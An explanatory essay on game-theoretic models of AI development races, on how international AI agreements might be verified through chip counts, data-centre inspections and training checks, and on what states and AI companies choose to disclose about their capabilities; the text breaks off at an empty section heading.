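*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

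A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 10, a team that abandons all precautions gains at most one point, which seldom changes the result. If µ is 0.5, recklessness can outweigh any difference in ability.

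Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows the capabilities of all the teams.

Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both choose the same safety level, s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning is worth es more than losing. But its own AI becomes more dangerous by x, which matters in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when es/µ is one half, so each team chooses a safety level of µ/(2e), or 1 if that is lower.

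If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), again up to a limit of 1. Stronger teams are more careful because they expect to win anyway.

When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the capability gap, d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other team can catch up only by lowering its own to s − d, and winning is then worth s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The other team therefore gives up the race as long as s is no higher than d/e, and the leader sets s at d/e. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

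Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition, but secrecy between rivals cannot produce it, because a team would also have to be ignorant of its own ability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that position in 2013, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is less plausible for companies that already sell advanced systems. The last two columns are the relevant comparison for a decision about verification.

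### Why knowing more can raise the risk

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. A team that takes risks therefore wins only if both teams are weak. When the teams know each other's capabilities too, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, however strong they both are.

With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 10, for example, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is below 2. Both teams are that weak in 4 percent of races. If they know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the gap is below 1, which happens in 19 percent of races.

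Less hostile teams can benefit from openness. A trailing team with an enmity of 0.5 gets half the value of the leader's success, so it gives up more readily when it sees it is behind. At that level, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge as long as µ is below about 1.7.

The paper's summary, that danger increases the more teams know about each other, is therefore broader than its results. Its practical advice is more careful, suggesting that teams share information when µ and enmity are both low and keep it private when either is high. The paper also warns that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

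### Adding luck

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this model but lets the state with the lower score win sometimes. The paper calls the advantage of a small lead "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 62 percent if it is 5, and 99 percent if it is 50. As decisiveness rises without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the higher score always wins.

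Luck makes the biggest difference to states that know they are evenly matched. In the earlier model, they abandon safety completely because the smallest advantage decides the race. When luck also matters, a state gains less by cutting corners. The formulas in the model with luck imply that evenly matched states with an enmity of 1 choose full safety if decisiveness is 2, half safety if it is 4, and one-tenth if it is 20.

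In the paper's main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Luck has less effect when each state knows only its own capability, because winners are then further ahead on average and a little luck hardly changes their chances or choices.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end or when a new technology is a version of an existing one. On that view, openness is most useful early. An AI race in which each system is mainly a larger version of the last would be decisive, so openness might make it more dangerous.

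One argument for openness depends on laggards giving up when they learn how far behind they are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back a risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a 2021 model by Stafford and others, a wider gap raised the risk when enmity was high. So a bitter rival that learns it is far behind may take more risks instead of giving up.

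### What the historical examples show

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities hidden** | South Africa's nuclear programme: no race followed | Soviet missiles in the 1950s: the United States thought it was far behind and built quickly |
| **Capabilities known** | Sputnik: the United States hurried and launched its own satellite four months later | Nuclear weapons under the NPT: most countries do not try to catch up |

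They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race by credibly revealing what missiles it had. That is doubtful, because Kennedy's government built a large missile force even after satellites had shown how few the Soviet Union had. The four cases are also a weak test of a model about safety, since they mostly show whether a country raced, not which precautions it gave up to go faster.

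The American atomic bomb project is closer to the model. Fear of a German bomb drove the work, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. The physicist Edward Teller worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. The scientists showed that ignition was improbable, but some stayed worried until after the first test in 1945.

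Accurate information about Germany might have allowed the Manhattan Project to be more cautious, which seems to support openness. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. By then the project had built up momentum, which the good news about Germany did not stop.

### When not knowing causes the rush

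In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., competitors choose how careful to be, but not when to deploy. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) asks when a developer should deploy a powerful AI that would become safer with more time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying an AI costs 10 and the AI has an even chance of working. The first side to deploy gains 60 if the AI works, and each side loses 100 if it fails and causes a disaster. Deploying first is worth −30 on average (half of 60, less half of 100, less 10). Waiting while the rival deploys an equally dangerous AI is worth −50. If each side expects the other to deploy, both prefer to go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

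Tan calls this situation the "suicide region". It covers every case in which deploying first is better than coming second but worse than no deployment at all. In this example, it includes any AI worth between 20 and 120 to the winner. A larger disaster does not deter either side, because each expects to suffer it whether it deploys or waits.

This result depends on the rival being ready to deploy. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival is two years from deployment, a developer can wait without immediately losing the race and use the time for safety research. Uncertainty is dangerous here because a developer that cannot rule out a rival's imminent deployment may act as if it is coming.

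Tan also expects monitoring to become dangerous near the end of the race. A laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may release an unsafe system first, which Tan calls a "breakout". He proposes promising the loser a share of the benefits. In the example, a share of about 45 percent would remove the suicide region. But the formal model does not include monitoring, so Tan's claims about its effects at both stages are informal arguments.

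Developers may also rush because they distrust each other's safety work. Suppose each side in the example believes its own AI has a 50 percent chance of working and its rival's has only a 40 percent chance. Each would then rather go first, however little the AI was worth, because it thinks going first lowers the risk of disaster. At least one of them must be wrong, and evidence about a rival's precautions could correct the mistake even if the rival's capabilities stayed secret.

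### When rivals can respond to each other

Two models from 2026 let firms change course when they learn what a rival is doing. In the first, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. AI poses no risk until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Either firm can keep to the safe pace and threaten to race if the other speeds up.

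The threat to race in response works only if a firm notices in time that its rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that progress stays hidden inside a firm for a fixed period before deployment. A firm that secretly speeds up can use this period to build a lead, which it keeps even if its rival then starts racing.

How much delay the arrangement can survive depends on the risk. For illustration, suppose racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 45 percent. Firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. The paper's formulas then give these results:

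| Yearly risk of disaster once AI is ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which both firms can keep to the safe pace |
|---|---|
| 2% | They race even with no delay |
| 3% | About 3.5 months |
| 5% | About 16 months |
| 10% | About 46 months |
| 25% or more | Any delay |

Openness matters when the risk is neither very low nor very high. At very low risk, the firms race even if they can see everything, and at very high risk they can hold back even if they see each other's progress late. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a firm could shorten the delay. This would make restraint possible but not certain, because in their model with delays, both firms race if each expects the other to.

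Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that can permanently stop racing but learn that a rival has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is short enough, the firms always stop eventually, but if it is too long, both may race until a disaster happens.

A partial improvement in monitoring can nevertheless make this second race worse. Suppose each firm has some trust in its rival but suspects it might never stop. With faster news, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops. Even faster news solves the problem, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow almost at once.

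### Why the models disagree

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once. Learning that a rival is close can make a team more reckless, but it cannot help the two slow down together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that knows its rival's progress can stay cautious because it can respond if the rival speeds up. The case for openness is therefore much stronger if developers can pause or slow down after they see what others are doing.

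The models also differ on whether the race ends. In Tan's model, the laggard sprints at the last minute because the first to deploy wins almost everything. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lead brings higher profits but never ends the race, so there is no last minute to sprint in. If one AI system could give its owner lasting control, the second model probably understates the danger of openness late in the race.

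The gap between rivals matters most when they cannot wait. A developer with a narrow lead could reasonably argue for hiding it to avoid starting a sprint. A developer with a wide lead has less excuse for secrecy, unless its rival is hostile enough to gamble. But if only developers with narrow leads refused to show their progress, rivals would take a refusal as a sign that the race was close, and the refusal itself could start that sprint.

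All these models assume that going faster means accepting more danger. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, while Tan assumes that time spent waiting makes the AI safer. If developers could take good precautions without losing time, they would have little reason to neglect safety, whatever they knew about their rivals. Openness about capabilities would then do less harm and also less to prevent accidents.

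Nobody has tested these theoretical results in a real AI race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) quantifies the pressures that make developers race. But it holds constant the share of effort that goes to each kind of research, so it cannot show how a developer would respond to news about a rival.

The nearest thing to a test is a laboratory game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices, which fits the fear that competitors who know they are behind will take risks. But the players had much less at stake than a government or an AI company. A closer test would run the same race with the players' positions sometimes shown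 and sometimes hidden.

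## What states would give up by accepting AI verification

Even if openness would make an AI race safer, a government would still consider what it would lose by letting a rival check its AI. The loss depends on what the inspectors would see. Researchers have described possible checks in some detail, but much of the technology they require does not exist yet.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for "large-scale" AI, meaning work that keeps thousands of advanced chips busy for several months. Companies and governments would declare their chips and what they use them for. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work took place and followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that no hidden data centres exist. Anyone cheating would need to defeat only the weakest of these checks.

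The evidence would come from six "layers". Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. In principle, any one layer could be enough to confirm compliance, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around the technical ones until researchers make much more progress.

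Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey a wider range of methods, some of which need little technology but a lot of access. The checks in the two works would remove different doubts and put different secrets at risk:

| What inspectors would check | Useful doubt the check removes | Other secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | How much computing power the state could put into AI | Suppliers, reserves and smuggling routes |
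| Location of data centres | Whether an attacker has found every site | Each site's layout, power supply and security |
| Training runs | Whether a stronger model is on its way, and how soon | Training methods, data and research plans |
| Model capabilities | How good the existing models are | The models themselves and their weaknesses |
| Military uses | Whether AI already helps with weapons or war planning | Targets, plans and intelligence sources |

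### Chips and data centres

In the simplest method Scher and Thiergart describe, states report their data centres and let inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Later, the time a chip takes to respond to signals from servers around the world could prove where it is. This method might reveal only the chip's general area, but in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away.

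A count of chips would still leave a lot of doubt about how strong a state's AI is. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a state whose methods were a year ahead could match a rival with three times as many chips.

Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which rivals can find with satellites and ordinary business records. A government that refused to declare these sites would preserve little ambiguity about its capabilities. It would have more ambiguity to protect if it had smaller hidden sites or chips at military bases. Barnett expects that some governments might stockpile chips before an agreement took effect and keep military data centres out of any tracking system.

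A declared location also helps an attacker. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But both countries also had submarines in secret positions at sea, so neither could destroy all of the other's weapons by striking the declared bases. The comparison is less reassuring for data centres, which cannot move or fire back. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into a small number of facilities to make monitoring easier, but an attacker would then need to hit fewer sites.

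### Training runs and models

Inspectors could check whether a data centre has trained a forbidden model by adding up the work its chips have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 chips run for 100 days and inspectors can account for 950,000 of the 1 million chip-days. A training run that needs 300,000 chip-days could not fit within the missing 50,000. But if training methods improve threefold each year, training the same model two years later will take only about 33,000 chip-days and could go unnoticed. Inspectors would have to account for more of the work every year, so a state that accepts the first checks should expect demands for more intrusive ones.

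Inspectors would confirm that the declared work is genuine by repeating random parts of it on computers that both sides trust. Their equipment would need the developer's code, its data and the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards. Stealing the weights would therefore give a thief the capability itself, whereas a thief with a warhead design would still have to build the warhead. Baker and colleagues propose using hardware that keeps the weights inside and releases only brief answers, but they doubt that today's chips are secure enough.

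Scher and Thiergart describe a check that would reveal much less. Inspectors would limit how fast data can enter and leave small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. Each group could still run a finished model to answer users' questions, but it could not work efficiently with other groups on a large training run. The inspectors would need to visit the data centre but would not need to see any code. A rival would learn that the state was not training a much stronger model there, but not how strong the state's existing models were.

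Tests of those models would also reduce that doubt. For instance, a state might agree to tests of how much its models help people make biological weapons, and the results would also give its rival some idea of the models' scientific ability. But Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests immature, so even a willing developer might not be able to show what its model can do. Some of the uncertainty about AI strength is therefore not deliberate, because the developer cannot resolve it either.

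### Military uses

Baker and colleagues include a possible limit on powerful models built specifically for military use. Inspectors could enforce it partly by checking the training material for weapons data. But small AI systems are often good enough for narrow military tasks, and the scheme would not cover them.

Checking how armed forces use a general model would reveal more. Under the scheme, states would declare users' prompts and the models' outputs. For a military user, these records could include targets and war plans. Even if inspectors' computers released only a verdict, a government would have to trust those computers with material it hides from most of its own officials.

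Governments with no secret AI research programme would face a similar problem. Barnett notes that rivals would still want to confirm that no such programme exists. A government might have to open a classified laboratory to prove that it does other work.

### Whether doubt about AI would deter an attack

A state with a finished nuclear warhead can retaliate against an attacker at once, but a state with an AI model must first use it to produce something harmful. How long that takes depends on the use. A model that is good at hacking might find a usable software flaw within days, whereas a weapon designed with AI could take years to build and test.

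Doubt about AI-assisted hacking could act as a deterrent, much as Baliga and Sjöström describe for other weapons. But when the doubt is about what a state might build later, its rival has a reason to attack before the state can finish. Iran was in that position with its uranium, which it could not use to retaliate.

The United States and China already have nuclear weapons to deter an open attack, so doubt about their AI would matter more for deterring covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. Deterring a saboteur takes more doubt than deterring an open attacker, because a saboteur may never be identified and so risks less. If a saboteur would lose only as much from retaliation as it could gain from sabotage, it will hold back only if it thinks damaging retaliation is at least 50 percent likely.

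Doubt about where a state's chips are may protect it better than doubt about what its AI can do. A saboteur who suspects there is another data centre cannot be sure of stopping the work, even if no other data centre exists. Likewise, an attacker who suspected there was an eleventh launcher could not be sure that a disarming strike would destroy them all.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology founder Alexandr Wang propose making such sabotage the basis of deterrence. A state would not try to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to disable the project, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual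 assured destruction.

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. Deterring an AI project instead requires a standing threat to attack before the project succeeds, which works only if states can see each other's projects. A rival cannot stop a project it has not detected, and it may attack a state that has no project if it wrongly believes one exists. The rival also has to act early, because once a state has trained a model, it can copy the weights to other sites, and destroying the original data centre would no longer remove the capability.

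Verification would help with all of this by showing rivals whether a dangerous project existed and how far along it was, but it would also show them what to attack. This proposal requires a state to stay vulnerable, which is hard to accept for a government that could hide or disperse its chips instead.

Hendrycks later argued, with Adam Khoja, that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligent AI against them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, object that this ignores the possibility that states could earn such trust. They also place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme of a debate about how likely a preventive war over AI is. Other scholars consider such a war much less likely. If those scholars are right, threatening sabotage would make a fairly stable situation more dangerous. But even if rivals can earn trust, states still need to see what they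 are doing, because earning trust requires conduct that others can observe.

### A lead that nobody announces

Patell and Guest consider a case in which the United States seemed about to gain AI powerful enough to impose its will on every other country. A rival that feared for its survival might attack first, but only if it believed that such an advantage was possible, that the United States was close to it, and that American leaders would use it to destroy their adversaries. Doubt about any of these would make an attack less attractive.

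Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival puts the chances of these at 30, 40 and 50 percent, which multiply to a 6 percent chance of disaster. If the disaster would do the rival 100 units of harm, and a preventive war that was sure to avert it would do 10, the rival attacks only if the chance of disaster is above 10 percent, so it waits. If inspectors then find that the United States is very close, the 40 percent rises to 90, the chance of disaster rises to 13.5 percent, and the rival attacks. If they find that it is far behind, the 40 percent falls to 10, the chance of disaster falls to 1.5 percent, and the rival still waits.

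By this arithmetic, a government that keeps its lead secret avoids provoking its rival. But a government that was far behind would be safer if it proved that it was, and if such governments did so, the rival would see a refusal as a sign of a lead, rather than of weakness as in Sobel's example. The rival might then attack a country that had shown it nothing.

A state that is ahead in AI can stay silent more safely if states that are behind also have reasons to stay silent. They may want to look strong in negotiations, or to hide their weakness from allies as Britain did in 1932. A rival also learns little from one AI company's secrecy if every AI company keeps its research secret. But the rival may not treat company secrets as merely commercial. Patell and Guest cite a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players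 of the board game Go. The researchers treated it as a sign of American state power.

### Promising not to misuse an advantage

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure rivals about its intentions instead of its capabilities. In their example, once inspections had shown that the United States was close to a decisive advantage, it would have to persuade the rival that the chance it would misuse that advantage was below 37 percent, down from 50. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and imminent, the chance would have to be below 10 percent. Ambiguity about capabilities therefore makes it easier to reassure a rival about intentions.

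Many familiar ways of showing good intentions would not work. An expensive peaceful gesture would not set a peaceful government apart, because an aggressive government would pay for it just as readily, having even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war. A public promise is more convincing if breaking it would damage the state's reputation, but a state that could dominate all others might not care. Even leaders who mean what they say may change their minds or lose office before their state becomes that powerful.

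More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country, where American companies could still use them remotely but the host could seize them if the United States broke its word. Or the United States could build only AI that is unable or unwilling to help attack other countries' independence. Rivals would then have to confirm that the AI they knew about met this condition and that the United States had no other powerful AI. Baker and colleagues describe much the same checks. The most convincing reassurance would therefore require the United States to give up most of its ambiguity, though it could keep more by offering weaker reassurance.

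Trying to reassure rivals can also reveal a capability by accident. The Pentagon protects its most secret weapons through special access programmes, and for some of these programmes it can leave details out of its reports and brief only a few members of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest ending this exception for weapons developed with AI. Rivals might welcome the extra oversight, or they might conclude that such weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, because the change would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

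### Copying and countermeasures

By Green and Long's reasoning, a state loses less by showing a model that can find new software flaws than by showing a single hacking tool, because the model can replace any tool that stops working. If the state proved it had such a model, a rival would know to improve its defences in general but not which flaws to repair.

AI verification carries a greater risk of copying than nuclear inspection does. Rivals who see proof that a model can do something new learn that the goal is achievable and worth paying for, and details of how the developer trained it could save them months of failed experiments. Third countries, including some that have made no promises in return, can learn from the same disclosure. Governments also have to consider private firms, whose methods and models are valuable property, whereas the secrets at risk in most nuclear inspections belong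 mainly to the state.

These risks depend on how much a check reveals. Rivals would get almost nothing to copy if inspectors reported only that a state had too few chips for a certain kind of training, but they would get a great deal from a detailed report on a successful training run.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two leading AI powers have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other about serious incidents. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported that their officials had discussed AI before the leaders met in Washington in September 2026. At that meeting, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and on what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by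 November.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent explained the plan in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology. The talks were also meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

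These plans remove very little uncertainty about each side's strength. A government can explain how it tests models without giving the results, and it can report an accident without describing everything the system involved can do. The announced plans don't require either side to count its chips, declare its data centres or admit inspectors. Barnett recommends that the two countries also exchange the locations of major data centres and information about their companies' unreleased AI. Even that would not be verification unless each country could check what the other told it.

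It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Officials may have meant the discussion of AI that Trump and Xi had when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that a trade board the two leaders set up held its first meeting by video on 13 November. By 21 November there was no clear report of a separate session on AI.

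Bessent said the leaders had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", in remarks quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but says nothing specific about armed forces.

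Bessent's version limits how the two countries would use AI, and each could comply without revealing how good its military AI is. It would also be very hard to verify. Inspectors might confirm that a weapon has a button for a human to press, but not that the army would still wait for someone to press it during a war.

Bessent and Xi spoke only about human control. Neither announced a policy of ambiguity, whereas Britain says openly that it is deliberately ambiguous about its nuclear forces. Their silence about military capabilities could be deliberate ambiguity or the ordinary secrecy that governments apply to most new weapons.

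### Reasons for refusing AI inspections

Barnett expects major powers to resist intrusive checks on AI today because they distrust each other and because military data centres and state research programmes are sensitive. He does not discuss whether a government might value its rival's uncertainty for its own sake. He thinks leaders could change their minds if they came to see verification as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe, and cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted close monitoring of nuclear sites despite their distrust.

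Governments that reject verification because they fear spying are the most likely to change their position if they come to see AI as more dangerous, because they could then decide that the risk to their secrets was worth taking. A government that relies on doubt about its capabilities to deter an attack is less likely to be persuaded this way. It would still expect to be attacked once the inspectors had reported, so it would need some other protection first.

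Other motives could explain why neither country has accepted inspections. A government may want to keep developing AI without limits, and so have no use for a way to enforce them. It may reasonably say that the technology is not ready, as Baker and colleagues found for the technical layers. It may also doubt that its rival would comply. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Chinese leaders might well suspect that the United States would use a list of their chips to tighten such controls.

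Trump's remark about guardrails suggests that he wants the United States to stay ahead, but it is not evidence that he values China's uncertainty about American capabilities. There is even less evidence about China's motives, because China has not explained in its public statements about the talks what it would refuse to show. Neither government has publicly turned down a specific offer of inspections, so it is too early to say that either has refused them.

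A narrower offer, such as the limit on data flowing between groups of chips, would help to show why a state was refusing verification. A state worried mainly about theft of its models should find the limit easier to accept than a full check of its training runs. If it refused even the limit, it might want to keep its rival unsure whether it was training a stronger model, or it might be training one in breach of the proposed agreement.

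Military data centres are the hardest case. A government might exclude them from verification because it feared attack, because they held secrets unrelated to AI, or because it wanted its rival to overestimate its computing power. Letting the government report only its total number of chips, and not their locations, would address the fear of attack. But inspectors would still have to enter the sites to confirm the total, so a government that only wanted to protect unrelated secrets could still refuse. Its rival could not tell whether it was protecting those secrets or bluffing about its computing power.

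## What AI developers keep vague and what they disclose

A company can rarely deter an attack by leaving others unsure how capable its AI is. Its main rivals are other companies, which hurt it by copying its methods, hiring away its staff or selling something cheaper, and this uncertainty does little to stop them. The company also depends on investors and customers, who are more willing to pay for abilities they have seen.

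An AI developer still has reasons to keep quiet. Competitors can copy a training method once they know it. Some figures can bring a model under regulation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and gives the developer extra duties. A developer may also have promised to add safeguards once its models become dangerous enough, so a worrying test result can delay a launch. Customers may put off buying the current model if they hear that a much better one is coming.

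Investors and customers mostly want to know what a model can do, while competitors also want to know how the company built it. A developer therefore has reason to publish good results, hide its methods and say little about models it uses only internally. Complete silence would hurt the developer for the reason Sobel gave about arsenals. If developers with good test scores publish them, customers will assume that a developer that publishes none did badly.

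It is harder to predict whether a company will disclose a model's dangerous abilities, because the same test result can attract customers and alarm regulators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that proving a model can find software flaws would bring a company 20 in new business but oblige it to add safeguards costing 30. Publishing would lose it 10 overall, so it would rather stay quiet. But if competitors had already proved the same of their models, and silence would lose it 15 in existing business, it would publish. The company could also avoid the choice by never testing for the ability. That would not be deliberate ambiguity, since the company would not know whether the model had the ability, but outsiders might be unable to tell the difference.

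OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 was an early example of selective disclosure. It reported that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, but gave no details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data or training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, because the same omissions serve both.

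### Scores for openness

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored leading developers on how much they tell the public. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses 100 indicators, such as whether a developer explains how it acquired its training data, and gives the developer one point for each indicator it satisfies.

| Edition | Developers scored | Average score out of 100 |
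|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 |

The fall in scores in 2025 probably overstates how much developers retreated from transparency, because the researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The rise in 2024 is better evidence of a real change, because the eight developers scored in both of the first two editions all improved, by 19 points on average, though OpenAI gained only one point. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that companies score considerably higher when they prepare their own reports for the researchers, so the scores partly measure the effort companies put into reporting.

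Stanford University (2025) reports that companies are opaque about crucial subjects, including training data and environmental impact. Developers also say little about the computing power they use for training and how people use their models after release. Secrecy about data and computing power fits the prediction that developers hide their methods. Secrecy about environmental impact may also fit, because a competitor could use electricity consumption figures to estimate the size of a training run.

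A developer can satisfy casual curiosity about its training data while revealing little. OpenAI has said that its o3 and o4-mini models were trained on public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from its users, trainers and researchers. The same would be true of many large language models, so a competitor learns almost nothing from the statement. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no points for it on the indicator about acquiring data.

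Companies that sell mainly to other businesses are much more open than those that sell to consumers. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. One likely reason is that business customers may worry about copyright claims and can ask about training data before they sign a contract, whereas few individual users would cancel a subscription because a company hadn't disclosed its training data. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these five want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one.

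The index covers what companies publish about their main released models, so it is a good way to check whether they hide their methods, but not how much they hide about models that nobody outside the companies has used.

### Results from models that nobody else can use

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, so readers could confirm those results without access to the model. These proofs are unusually strong evidence of the model's ability, and competitors cannot learn from them how to build anything similar. But finished proofs do not show how often the model fails or what else it can do.

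Anthropic made a similar choice with four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods. The papers drew on unreleased versions of its Claude models. On the same day, news emerged that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff not to put such problems to the company's models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. He reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI has not confirmed the report.

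If the report is accurate, OpenAI had a reason for secrecy that has little to do with competitors. A company that finds a flaw in widely used encryption has to hide it until banks and software makers can repair their systems, because announcing it sooner would help criminals. States may instead hide flaws in a rival's software to exploit them.

Some disclosures go further than the prediction allows, because they concern internal use. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic designed the measure and used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders have to take the figure largely on trust. But a company that only wanted to look harmless would not have published it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes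 that a recent report about Anthropic speeding up development with AI added to fears of systems that build more powerful successors on their own. It also notes that some people in the field want regulation to prevent this.

OpenAI has also published a measure of its own progress, the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI proposed the measure to track progress across the field and help pace it. Competitors can learn from this measure how fast OpenAI is improving, but not how it does so.

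The release of GPT-6 Astra counts against the idea that a company will stay vague to avoid its own safety commitments. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. It limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The announcement brought restrictions, but it also signaled to investors that OpenAI had an exceptionally strong model, a claim most of them could not check.

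All these examples come from companies that chose to publish something. They are good evidence of the form disclosure takes, but they cannot show how many results the same companies withheld.

### Letting in outside investigators

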